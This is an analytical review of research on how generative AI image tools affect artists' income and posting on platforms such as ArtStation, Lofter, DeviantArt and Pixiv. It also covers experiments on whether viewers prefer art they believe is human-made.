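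Clients can push fees down without using a generator. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of Bangladeshi freelancers, one freelancer reported that a client justified a low offer by saying "I can do this with AI, too." Another complained that people now design logos for "one, two, three dollars". He blamed first the inexperienced newcomers who underbid everyone else, then AI and template sites such as Canva. AI may be partly responsible for the newcomers, if it lets people with little training offer logo design. Interviews can't show how much each factor contributed.

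In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared anime commissions with other genres on China's leading art outsourcing platform after a powerful anime image generator was leaked. They found that average prices fell sharply, while orders and total revenue rose. Artists who used the generator to finish several pictures a day could do well in such a market, but those who still spent two days on each picture would have to accept the lower price or find clients willing to pay more for work made without it.

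### Surveys by illustrators' groups

Surveys by professional associations and trade publications vary widely on how many artists say AI has cost them work. Almost half of UK illustrators reported losses in the Association of Illustrators survey, while the *Brave New World?* report of January 2026 found that nearly a third had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, according to The Independent. Among illustrators in the Society of Authors, 26 percent reported cancelled or redirected commissions and 37 percent reported lower earnings (Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*). In a 2026 survey of 689 British comics creators, 36 percent believed or knew they had lost work or income to generative AI, according to The Daily Cartoonist.

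The results vary partly because the questions differ. Asking whether illustrators have lost a commission is narrower than asking whether AI has affected their work or income. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026*, about 60 percent of 403 illustrators answered yes to the broader question, 12 percent said no, and the rest weren't sure. Of those who said AI had affected them significantly, 16 percent felt fairly paid, compared with 38 percent of those who reported no effect. The magazine acknowledges that it can't tell whether AI lowered illustrators' rates or whether illustrators were blaming AI for a slow year.

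The associations are also campaigning on the subject. Five of them published *Brave New World?* to call for licensing and payment, according to Creative Boom's article of the same name. The Association of Illustrators opened its invitation to *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a 2026 survey, with a list of harms that included reduced fees and style imitation, and said it would use the answers in its campaigning. Illustrators who had noticed no change might therefore have been less likely to respond, so the percentages probably overstate how common the losses are, even if the individual answers are true.

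Artists' income can also rise while many of them lose work to AI. In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58 percent of respondents had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income was up 10 percent on the year (PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026)). About 600 of 3,000 members replied. Photographers who had given up the trade were unlikely to reply, and those who remained may have raised their prices or picked up former competitors' clients. In a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, median earnings were rising for full-timers in the United States and Britain but shrinking for part-timers (The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025)). If AI removes the small jobs first, the people who depend on them may leave the profession, raising the average income of those who remain.

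### Official earnings figures

Large government surveys avoid the self-selection that can bias questionnaires about AI. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) used two such surveys from the United States, covering 2017 to 2024, to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. He found little evidence that exposure had reduced earnings. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, though the difference was modest. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis adds that artists in exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022 onwards, so some may have kept up their income by working more.

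This is the best evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024. It is less informative about illustrators, because the exposure index measures how much of a job a language model could do. Composers score about 0.70 on it, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04. Makridis also used the release of ChatGPT as the turning point, although the image generators had appeared several months earlier. One of the two surveys leaves out the self-employed, and American employment statistics put illustrators in the same occupation as painters and sculptors. A sharp fall in pay among freelance fantasy illustrators could easily fail to show up in these averages.

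### Other reasons for a bad year

Artists' incomes were falling long before image generators became available. People in the UK who work mainly as visual artists earn a median of £12,500 a year from self-employment, according to the research centre CREATe. Median self-employed income fell by 47.5 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image generators arrived near the end of that period, so they can explain very little of the fall. But artists who earn this little may have no savings to fall back on if they lose a few more commissions.

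Illustrators also mention causes other than AI. In interviews with Creative Boom, the printmaker Spencer Wilson blamed the "sheer volume" of illustrators for hire, and others pointed to the weak economy. Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* quotes an illustrator who commissioned cover art for around £450 fifteen years ago and is now offered £350. Another had lost clients because magazines closed and agencies lost contracts. AI didn't start these trends, though it may have made them worse.

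The games industry, which employs many concept artists, has had its own slump. Farhan Noor, who keeps a public tally of layoffs, counted about 10,500 in 2023 and 14,600 in 2024. Studios had hired heavily during the pandemic, then faced slower sales and higher borrowing costs. A concept artist laid off in 2023 may have lost her job because her studio cancelled a game. If she then took private commissions, she competed with illustrators who had never worked in games. Their orders would fall just as image generators were spreading, and they could easily blame AI for the whole loss.

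Budget cuts and generative AI can also both reduce employment at the same studio. A company that has to cut costs may lay off half of its concept artists and expect the rest to cover the work with an image generator. In that case, the budget caused the layoffs, but AI might be why the studio doesn't hire again when its finances recover.

### A comparison with self-published novels

The book market gives some idea of what happens when AI-made work is sold in bulk without labels. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Novels in which the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20 percent of the titles but earned 11 percent of the revenue.

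Human authors seem to have lost income anyway. Revenue per book from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven genres and rose only in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text was least common. Across the whole sample, the number of books with any sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These totals exaggerate the fall in revenue per book, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so its earliest figures cover only new books, which usually sell more than older ones.

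Unlike the stock-image study, this one has no comparable market that kept AI out, so changes in readers' tastes or in Amazon's recommendations could explain part of the decline. But it shows how artists could lose income even if most buyers preferred human work. Generated pictures cost almost nothing to make, and thousands of them can take a noticeable share of sales even if each one sells badly. Crowding may also discourage people from posting. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee found that illustrators on the Japanese site Pixiv who didn't adopt AI uploaded less after a major generator launched.

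### What would settle the size of the effect

The evidence is good enough to say that artists have lost some work to image generators. The amount is harder to estimate because none of the studies covers all of an illustrator's income.

| | Jobs or sales | Fees or earnings | Competitors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Artists' own reports | Artists' own reports | Not counted | Self-selected artists, no comparison group |
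| Goldberg and Lam | Whether each image ever sold | Prices fixed by the site | Active sellers | One stock-image site |
| Hui and colleagues | Contracts per freelancer | Earnings on Upwork | Not counted | Ends within eight months |
| Chin and colleagues | Share of job posts | Posted budgets, all AI-related work | Not counted | No totals or comparison group |
| Makridis | Employment | Annual earnings | Not counted | Broad occupations, index for language models |

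The most useful missing data would be the yearly income of the same few thousand illustrators from about 2018 onwards, taken from tax records or invoices. Researchers would need to include people who had since left the profession, and to separate fields such as fantasy art and medical illustration. They could then compare artists whose work generators imitated early with those whose work they imitated later or badly. Invoices would show whether someone had lost income through fewer jobs or lower fees, and a record of hours would show who had kept up their income only by working evenings.

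Clients' records could help show whether AI images replaced commissioned work. If a publisher commissioned 40 covers in 2021 and 25 in 2026, for example, its accounts could show whether it generated the other 15 with AI, bought stock images or published fewer books. Upwork and the large commission sites could help sooner by publishing monthly figures, starting before the summer of 2022, for the number of illustration jobs, the fees clients actually paid and the number of artists bidding.

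## What happened on art platforms that admitted or banned AI images

Artists can respond to image generators by posting less, moving to another site or asking the site they use to change its rules. Their choice seems to depend partly on the site's policy. In early 2023, one Chinese art site banned AI-made work and another launched an image generator within two weeks of each other, and researchers have compared what artists did next. Other researchers have studied uploads on Pixiv, DeviantArt and Reddit. The best-known dispute was on ArtStation, where some artists have been asking for a ban since 2022.

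### ArtStation from 2022 to 2026

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and the Unreal Engine, bought ArtStation in 2021. By December 2022, many AI-made pictures were appearing on the site's front page. Kotaku's *Some Of My Favorite Images From ArtStation's AI Protests* dates the backlash to 13 December. The illustrator Nicholas Kole and the costume designer Imogen Chayes did much to start it. Artists posted a "No AI art" badge to their portfolios until it covered almost the whole front page, according to GamesRadar+'s *ArtStation protests intensify after Epic says it won't ban AI images*.

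Many of the protesters worried that employers would no longer find them. In 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, the game artist Jon Neimeister said that art directors used ArtStation to look for people to hire and would leave if AI-made work flooded it. He might have accepted AI-made work with proper tags and filters. A storyboard artist in the same article thought tags and filters would not be enough and wanted a ban.

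Epic refused, replying that ArtStation's guidelines "do not prohibit the use of AI", although people should post only work they had created and be open about how they made it. Moderators also took down many of the first protest images, which made artists angrier, according to Kotaku Australia's *ArtStation Responds To AI Controversy, Makes Things Worse* (2022). Stanton reported in *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* that some users deleted their accounts, but it is unclear how many.

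By 16 December ArtStation had added a NoAI tag, which artists could use to forbid AI training on their work (Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*). The tag was off by default. ArtStation wrote in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* that it didn't want rules that would "stifle AI research and commercialization" if the developers respected copyright and artists' choices. Leaving the tag off neither allowed nor forbade training, and copyright law would decide whether it was permitted. One user replied with a picture called *Off By Default*, arguing that the tag was meaningless if artists had to act to protect themselves. On 9 February 2023 ArtStation added a filter that let visitors hide AI-made work in its galleries, search results and marketplaces.

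On 10 August 2026 KitBash, a company that runs two platforms for 3D artists, took over ArtStation from Epic Games. Epic wanted to concentrate on the next version of the Unreal Engine, Fortnite and its games store, according to its *KitBash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*. On 2 September KitBash reversed the 2022 default by turning NoAI on for every new and existing project. Artists can turn it off to permit training. ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Search engines can still index the portfolios, so recruiters can find them.

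*ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) reports that artists' reactions mostly ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late". The second reaction is reasonable, since AI companies had years to copy the site and the new setting can't remove a picture from a model already trained on it.

The new default also doesn't reduce the number of AI-made pictures on ArtStation. The company admitted that its AI label and filters had not stopped these pictures from burying other work, and promised better tools. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* points out that it did not explain what they would be or when they would arrive. One artist asked on X why ArtStation didn't ban AI-made work, which would solve the problem with less effort. Creative Bloq notes that the company's reply didn't answer the question. The company said only that it was working out how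 to handle "complex workflows", presumably meaning pictures made partly with AI. A ban would need a rule for such pictures, but an effective filter would need one too.

### What a NoAI tag does

DeviantArt introduced the "noai" marker in November 2022 and invited other sites to use it (*All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, 2022). A site adds this short line to a web page's code to ask AI developers not to use the page's content. The site's server can also send the same request with the page. The marker works only if operators program their crawlers to look for it and obey it. ArtStation also added a rule against such use to its terms of service, which might help an artist make a legal complaint but doesn't block copying.

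A blocking service such as Cloudflare sits between the website and its visitors, tries to recognise crawlers and refuses to send them the page. This can stop a crawler that would have ignored the tag. A crawler that behaves like an ordinary web browser is harder to stop, and Voelker, Zhao and Savage, who studied defences against AI crawlers, note that few tools are meant to withstand a determined company with plenty of money. ArtStation also acknowledges that it can't make public pictures impossible to scrape.

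A default setting matters even if some companies ignore it, because many artists never change their settings. It also affects whether artists trust the site. DeviantArt made its own damaging mistake with a default in 2022, and researchers have estimated how artists responded.

### Finding a fair comparison

The stock-image study was a natural experiment, which uses a real event, such as a policy change on one platform, to estimate cause and effect. Its control group was the markets for branded pictures, which stayed closed to AI.

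A control group is harder to find when a new policy affects everybody on a platform at once. Researchers can instead compare artists who joined at different times, to separate the policy's effect from the loss of interest that some artists show after their first year anyway. Suppose artists who joined a site a year before it launched an image generator uploaded four pictures each in the month before the launch and two in the month after. Suppose also that an earlier group's uploads fell from four to three after its own first year, before the launch. The launch would then account for only one picture of the two-picture drop.

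Researchers can also compare artists whose work generators imitate well against others on the same site, such as jewellery makers. A weakness of the first method is that the two groups reach the same stage of membership in different months, so other events could affect only one of them. In the second, AI may also change the control group's behaviour.

### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese site for illustrators, banned AI-made artwork on 22 February 2023. It said it would review earlier uploads and punish people who broke the rule. On 6 March, Lofter, a larger Chinese site where people post fan art, writing and photography, launched a tool that made profile pictures from text prompts. Many users objected, and Lofter withdrew the tool two days later.

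Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) used these two decisions as natural experiments in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. They compared artists who had joined each platform at different times. For example, they compared artists who joined Lofter 12 months before the launch with a control group who joined 15 to 19 months before it. The analysis covered 140,061 artists on Lofter and 24,178 on Graffiti Kingdom.

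Artists became less active on Lofter and slightly more active on Graffiti Kingdom. The table shows two measures from the study's online appendix, *Platform AI Policies*, with the first converted to percentages.

| | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofter: average uploads per artist | −23% | −45% | −44% |
| Lofter: share of artists who uploaded anything | −2.8 points | −6.5 points | −6.6 points |
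| Graffiti Kingdom: average uploads per artist | +19% | +13% | −7% |
| Graffiti Kingdom: share of artists who uploaded anything | +1.6 points | +1.4 points | +0.9 points |

(The main calculations used the logarithm of each artist's uploads plus one. Those results are harder to read as percentages, because most artists upload nothing in a typical month.)

The evidence that uploads fell on Lofter is convincing. Huang and colleagues found the fall with every method they tried, including one that compared artists' uploads with their own a year earlier, and it was still present after six months. The size of the fall is less certain because the methods gave quite different estimates.

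The evidence for a rise on Graffiti Kingdom is weaker. The 19 percent increase in the first month could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 35 percent. The second month's figure is only weak evidence of a rise, and the third month's fall could easily be chance. Another version of the analysis found a small increase that lasted six months, but in a conference summary, Fu (2026) claimed only that activity rose "at least in the short term". The averages may also hide part of the effect, since the ban should have stopped some people from uploading AI-made pictures while encouraging others to post their own work.

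Huang and colleagues checked five other Chinese art sites and found that none had taken any action on AI at the time. The opposite results on the two platforms also make it unlikely that general news about AI explains both. But Lofter launched its generator only 12 days after Graffiti Kingdom's ban. Some artists who used both sites may have posted more on Graffiti Kingdom because they were angry with Lofter, so part of the increase there may be due to Lofter's generator.

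### Why a tool that lasted two days mattered

People could use Lofter's generator for only two days, so competition from its pictures can't explain a fall that lasted six months. Lofter also said on launch day that it had not trained the tool on users' work. It apologised twice in March and promised new protections, including a separate area for AI-made work. Huang and colleagues found no public evidence that it ever created this area.

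The researchers think artists reacted to what the launch suggested about Lofter's plans. A site that offers a generator may later promote AI-made pictures, or care less about keeping the people who draw. An illustrator who expects this has less reason to spend years building an audience there. A ban suggests that a site will continue to value human work, even before moderators have removed many pictures. In *When Adding is Subtracting*, a summary from NYU Stern, the researchers argue that people learn from a company's decisions about AI "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued".

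The artists who cut back most on Lofter were those who were more popular, those who also posted on other platforms, and those who disliked AI. This fits the explanation, since a well-known artist with followers elsewhere loses little by leaving. Their withdrawal is a problem for the platform because it depends on popular artists to attract visitors.

Huang and colleagues also used a language model to sort Lofter posts by attitude and the reason given for it. The main objections were that AI would replace artists, that its pictures were poor, and that it infringed copyright. Eleven art students checked samples of the posts, and the model's choice of reason matched their majority view 81 percent of the time.

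It is hard to separate artists' reactions to a policy's message from their fear of scraping. An artist might have stopped posting on Lofter because she thought it no longer valued human work, or because she didn't believe its promise about training data. Both are reactions to the platform rather than to the tool, but a binding promise not to train on uploads would help with the distrust and might do little for artists who feel their work isn't valued.

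Artists also complained when the maker of Clip Studio Paint, a drawing program popular with manga artists, announced an experimental image generator based on Stable Diffusion. The company dropped the generator within days.

### DeviantArt's generator

DeviantArt launched an AI image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. Many artists were furious that their pictures could be used to train AI by default. DeviantArt reversed the default within two days and kept the generator, but some artists had already deactivated their accounts or stopped posting.

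In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) studied 6,835 artists whose work DeviantArt had chosen for its daily selection. She excluded anyone who used AI and compared digital artists with makers of handmade jewellery, dolls and woodwork. After the launch, digital artists posted 21 percent fewer pictures a month than expected from the comparison group.

She then looked at 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. Digital artists had not cut back their posting there relative to the craft artists, which suggests that they were still making pictures but withholding some of them from DeviantArt. The difference in Instagram popularity between the pictures they shared on DeviantArt and the ones they withheld was about the same as before, so they don't seem to have been withholding only their best work.

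The Instagram comparison is the most useful part of the study. Several powerful generators came out in the second half of 2022, and a general fear of AI could have made digital artists post less everywhere, but it would not easily explain why they cut back on one site and not the other. However, Lin's sample includes only artists good enough for DeviantArt to feature, and beginners may have reacted differently.

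### What AI-made pictures did to Pixiv

Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, began to admit AI-made work under special rules in October 2022. Uploaders must declare it, viewers can filter it out, and the site ranks it separately by popularity. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected 15.2 million works posted between January 2022 and early January 2024. Uploaders had marked about 2.5 million of them as AI-made.

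Weekly uploads rose from about 130,000 to 200,000 between October 2022 and May 2023, while the number of comments stayed about the same. Wei and Tyson report that views didn't keep pace either, but they infer this from AI-made work receiving a smaller share of views than of uploads, not from total views. Viewers bookmarked AI-made pictures roughly in proportion to their share of uploads, but rarely commented on them. By April 2023 these pictures received 32 percent of bookmarks on new work, while their share of comments that year was about 12 percent.

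The mix of subjects changed as well. The share of adult pictures rose from about 20 percent to over 30 percent, and the share of works with tags for female characters rose from 41 to 53 percent. Wei and Tyson measured variety with the Gini index, which is 0 if every tag is equally common and approaches 1 as a few tags dominate. The index rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in six months, but it did not rise when they left out works with female characters, so the loss of variety came mostly from those works.

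Wei and Tyson counted 66,463 people who joined Pixiv to post human-made work in the first four months of 2023, down from 69,326 in the same months of 2022. They describe this as a fall of 4.3 percent, though measured against the 2022 figure it is 4.1 percent. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because there is no control group and a change that small could have many causes. The number of new creators recovered after May 2023, when Pixiv banned AI imitations of a particular artist's style and barred all AI-made work from Fanbox, its paid subscription service. Some human artists also left around that time in protest at what they saw as abuse of AI.

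A newer Pixiv study by Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with a control group of comic artists before and after 3 October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at anime. Comic artists were a reasonable control because image generators then could not reliably draw the same character from one panel to the next. In November 2022, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4 percent of comics.

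Among people already posting on Pixiv, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists'. The decline was larger, at 14.3 percent, for those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions. It was also larger for artists who drew characters from series popular with AI users. New illustrations attracted fewer bookmarks. The illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid tags common on AI-made pictures and to draw characters from more series.

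Wei and Tyson, by contrast, found that long-standing members stayed as active as before. Both results could be right, because Wei and Tyson looked at totals over time, and a steady total can hide a loss if activity would otherwise have grown. Kim and colleagues estimated that loss by assuming illustrators would have followed the same trend as comic artists. If AI also discouraged some comic artists, the true effect on illustrators would be larger than 10.1 percent.

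The two studies also give different impressions of how much AI users post. Wei and Tyson found that the typical AI creator uploaded only two more works than the typical human creator. Kim and colleagues found that new illustrators who mainly used AI averaged about 15 uploads a month, compared with three for other new illustrators. Because the first study's figure is a median and the second's is an average, a small number of very heavy uploaders could explain most of the gap. If so, a daily upload limit would be quite effective, since it would not affect most people.

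### Art forums that banned AI on Reddit

Each forum on Reddit has its own volunteer moderators and rules. Of the 57 art forums that Matatov and colleagues examined, 24 banned AI-made images, 33 had no rule about them, and none explicitly welcomed them.

In 2022 and 2023, posts that were openly AI-made or drew accusations of being so accounted for 0.49 percent of image posts, both in forums that banned AI images and in those that didn't. The bans may still have reduced AI-made images, since forums with more of them had more reason to introduce a ban. Matatov and colleagues also couldn't tell when each forum had adopted its rule, so some of the posts probably came before the ban.

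Newcomers posted about a quarter of the openly AI-made images, though they posted less than 7 percent of images overall. Matatov and colleagues then checked how many newcomers posted again at least a month after their first picture:

| | Forums that banned AI | Forums with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers whose first post was openly AI-made | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| All newcomers who posted images | 23.5% | 18.7% |

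People who began by posting an AI-made image were almost as likely to stay as anyone else in forums without a rule on AI images, but much less likely to stay in forums with a ban. Moderators may have removed their posts or banned the newcomers themselves, and other members may have been unwelcoming. The forums could also differ in other ways, such as how active their moderators are. People who want a human-made-only forum may see losing these newcomers as the purpose of the ban, especially since about half of the later images posted by those who stayed were also openly AI-made.

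Comments accusing a picture of being AI-made became more negative during 2023, especially in forums that didn't ban AI images. Matatov and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of these comments. Between the first and last three months of the year, the negative share rose from 28 to 51 percent in forums without a ban and from 39 to 42 percent in forums with one. Perhaps this is because members can report a suspicious picture to the moderators where there is a ban, but may feel that they can only complain in public where there isn't. Attitudes to AI were also hardening in general, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

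People may also have stopped admitting that they used AI. Accusations stayed high for some time after openly AI-made posts began to decline. If newcomers learned that disclosing AI use attracted hostility, a ban could have reduced disclosure more than it reduced the use itself.

### Do the results still apply?

Artists posted less on Lofter, DeviantArt and Pixiv after AI image generators launched. The estimated fall was largest on Lofter, at up to 45 percent, and smallest on Pixiv, at about 10 percent. Lofter and DeviantArt launched their own generators, whereas an outside company launched the one that affected Pixiv. Artists may therefore react more strongly when their own platform promotes AI than when AI-made pictures appear there. However, the studies covered different artists and used different control groups. Kim and colleagues also warn that studies of popular or productive artists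 can exaggerate the average effect.

There is less agreement about whether bans bring artists back. Uploads on Graffiti Kingdom rose a little, but the increase may not have lasted. Pixiv gained new creators after it tightened its rules, but that finding has no control group. Neither result shows that banning AI images would make ArtStation busier. A ban could still make the site more useful to art directors, which was Neimeister's concern in 2022, but none of these studies measured that.

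The data all end by early January 2024, and some of the findings depend on what generators could do then. Current programs can keep a character recognisable across several pictures, so comic artists would no longer make a good control group. Undeclared AI-made work is also harder to spot now. Researchers would count what they missed as human-made, so human artists could be posting much less without any fall in the figures. The tiny share of AI-made posts found on Reddit is probably out of date for the same reason.

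The Lofter result may be less out of date, because artists' reactions to a platform's policy depend less on picture quality. But an announcement that shocked people in March 2023 might not surprise them now. By 2024, the Chinese painters whom Meng and colleagues followed had become much more positive about using generative AI, but still worried about copyright. Researchers could use ArtStation's new default to test this by comparing what the same artists upload there and on other portfolio sites before and after September 2026. They would need to separate the effect of the NoAI setting from that of the new owner.

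## Whether viewers and buyers prefer work they believe is human-made

Artists who work without AI could charge more if buyers care who made a picture. Most experiments suggest that viewers do care. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled many of these experiments to estimate an average effect. When people knew that AI had helped make a picture, they rated basic visual qualities such as colour slightly lower and liked the picture slightly less. They also saw moderately less meaning, skill and creativity in it. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular audience.

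In the basic experiment, researchers show the same picture to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that an AI did. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the groups' average ratings must come from the label. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary. By convention, a result of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, a small effect is about 0.4 points.

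### Three label experiments

*Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* reports a recent study with 92 participants. Those who believed that people had made a set of artworks gave it an average score of 5.12, while those who believed AI had made the same set gave it 4.47. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper gives an effect size of 0.22, which doesn't match its own averages and standard deviations. The AI label clearly reduced how much participants liked the works and how sincere and moving they found them. The evidence that it made the works seem less beautiful was weaker.

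*Defending humankind* describes four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants thought a work was less creative when it was labelled as AI-made, and then felt less awe at it. According to PsyPost (2023), both paintings in the third experiment were made by AI, and only people with strongly human-centred beliefs about creativity rated the one labelled as AI-made lower. Other participants rated the two about the same.

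De Rooij himself questions how well such experiments apply to working artists. Many of them present the AI as an artist working on its own, which may raise fears that AI will replace human artists, he said in Dolan (2026), *Bias against AI art is so deep*. Artists usually treat AI as one of their materials. However, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people also valued art less when the label said AI had only helped a person, so an honest "AI-assisted" label may still make people value an illustrator's work less.

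The format of the experiment matters too. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found no reliable preference for human art in ratings from 250 people, but did find one when another 102 people had to choose between two works. The second method is closer to shopping on a portfolio site or in an artist alley, where people also see many works side by side.

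People may also give human work a bonus without penalising AI work. Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found this pattern in advertising and persuasive writing, according to MIT Sloan. If it holds for pictures, a "human-made" label would help an artist more than an AI label on a competitor's work would.

### When nobody supplies a label

People often see pictures online without knowing how they were made. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, showed 201 people unlabeled human-made and AI-made images. Participants rated how much they liked each image from 0 to 100, and how likely it was that AI had made it.

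On average, participants liked the AI-made images much more, scoring them 59.2 points against 47.3 for the human-made ones. They couldn't tell which images were which, and were slightly more likely to attribute the AI-made ones to people. Yet the more strongly participants suspected that an image was AI-made, the less they liked it, whoever had made it. This effect was larger among older people and those who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to interest in art. Grassini and Koivisto warn that the preference for AI-made images applies only to the images they chose, since a different set of human paintings could have scored higher than the AI-made ones.

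Without labels, though, it is hard to tell whether participants marked images down because they suspected AI or suspected AI because they didn't like the images.

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined this with a much larger set of answers, from an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten published in autumn 2024. The 11,123 people who took it judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and then named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to everyone else and how readily each person answered "human". The gap was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites. Even for the AI-made *Ancient Gate*, 22 percent of those who liked it best thought it was human-made, compared with 9 percent of other people.

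The test also asked for people's opinion of AI art, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive):

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Of those, believed a human made it | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| Chose an AI-made favourite and believed it human | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |

More than a third of the people who most disliked AI art picked an AI-made picture as their favourite and thought a person had made it. People can object to how a picture was made and still enjoy looking at it without being hypocrites, particularly if they don't know AI made it.

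Chen and colleagues think people may treat their own enjoyment as evidence, assuming that a picture that moves them must have been made by a person. The link between liking a picture and thinking it human was strongest among people who disliked AI art, which suggests that belief also affects enjoyment. But there was still a 17-point gap among AI art's biggest fans, who had little reason to mark it down. The same link appeared in an older experiment on poetry, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Some of the penalty that Grassini and Koivisto found probably comes from people guessing "AI" for pictures they already disliked. Such guessing can't explain the results of the label experiments, because the researchers chose which label each group saw.

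The test-takers were readers of one blog, and the blog's author had left out AI-made images with obvious faults. The percentages may not hold for art buyers in general.

### AI as helper or as artist

Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 US residents to name their favourite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. Sixty-two percent said they would like it less, 32 percent said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5 percent said they would like it more. Eighty-one percent thought human art and AI art differ in emotional value.

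They were more generous to people who use AI as a tool. Asked whether such people are artists, 42 percent said yes, but only if they give the AI significant guidance. Another 13 percent said yes without conditions, 31 percent said no, and the rest were unsure. More than a third found it acceptable for AI to create digital art, a larger share than for films, television or podcasts.

The survey was small, and its question about a favourite work is unusual. Someone who has loved *The Starry Night* for 20 years would lose a good deal if they learned that van Gogh had never existed, but much less if they learned the same about the artist behind a poster they had just seen in a café.

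### Why the maker might matter

One explanation is that the quality of a picture is hard to judge directly, so people may use the effort that went into it as a clue, and assume that a generated picture took none. If so, viewers should think better of an AI-made picture after learning that someone spent 80 hours revising it. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review from September 2025, lists this as an open question, along with whether watching an AI produce a picture would improve viewers' opinion of it.

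Some indirect evidence suggests that effort is not the whole explanation. In the experiment in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, participants gave people more credit for an image made with a personalised AI than for one made with a standard AI. However, they did not find the image more beautiful, and were no more willing to call it "true art". Recognising a person's contribution apparently did not make the picture itself more appealing.

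Another possibility is that people want contact with the maker, as many of the queer artists interviewed by Taylor and colleagues did. Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon tested a version of this idea in five experiments with more than 1,500 people, according to PsyPost. They expected viewers to feel less awe, and therefore less empathy, when no human mind was behind the work. In the first experiment, visitors at two large art museums looked at paintings of human suffering. AI art did not produce the same empathy as human art. The meta-analysis also fits this explanation, since the AI label affected the meaning people saw in a work more than how they judged its visual qualities.

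*Defending humankind* also found less awe, but explains it differently. It argues that AI art threatens people's belief that creativity is uniquely human, and that they defend this belief by rating the art lower. Its third experiment supports this, because people who did not hold the belief strongly showed no bias. If the bias came only from missing contact with a maker, some of them should have shown it too. But people who think creativity is uniquely human may also be the ones who care most about contact with the artist, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

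In experiments that Ionela Bara described in Scientific American, people who read how a generator learns found AI-made pictures less morally acceptable but no less attractive. In her second experiment, hearing that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised did not win these people over. Her third tested automatic reactions in people who had read no explanation, and found no strong tendency to link either AI art or human art with "good" or "bad". Moral disapproval therefore seems to be learned, and it doesn't by itself make a picture look worse.

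Disapproval could still affect what people buy. In an ArtTactic survey, 44 percent of new collectors said they would be more interested in AI-generated art if artists benefited from the purchase and were paid fairly for the use of their work in training. The effort and contact explanations don't account for why payment would matter.

Finally, people may follow the norms of their group. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese community that commissions anime-style characters, where members expect artists to oppose AI publicly. A buyer there who praised a generated picture would risk her standing with other members. None of these experiments isolates that pressure, but researchers could do so by asking some participants to rate AI-labelled pictures in private and others to rate them in front of fellow fans. Much lower scores in public would suggest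 that participants based their ratings partly on what other fans would think.

### What people say they would pay

An often-repeated figure, cited by Shen and colleagues among others, is that 79 percent of people would not pay the same for AI-generated art as for human-made work. It comes from *Digital Disruption in Art* (2024), for which Włodarczyk put three questions to the audience of a YouTube channel about economics and business. The question about price drew 639 answers over a week. Eleven percent said they would pay the same and 10 percent had no opinion.

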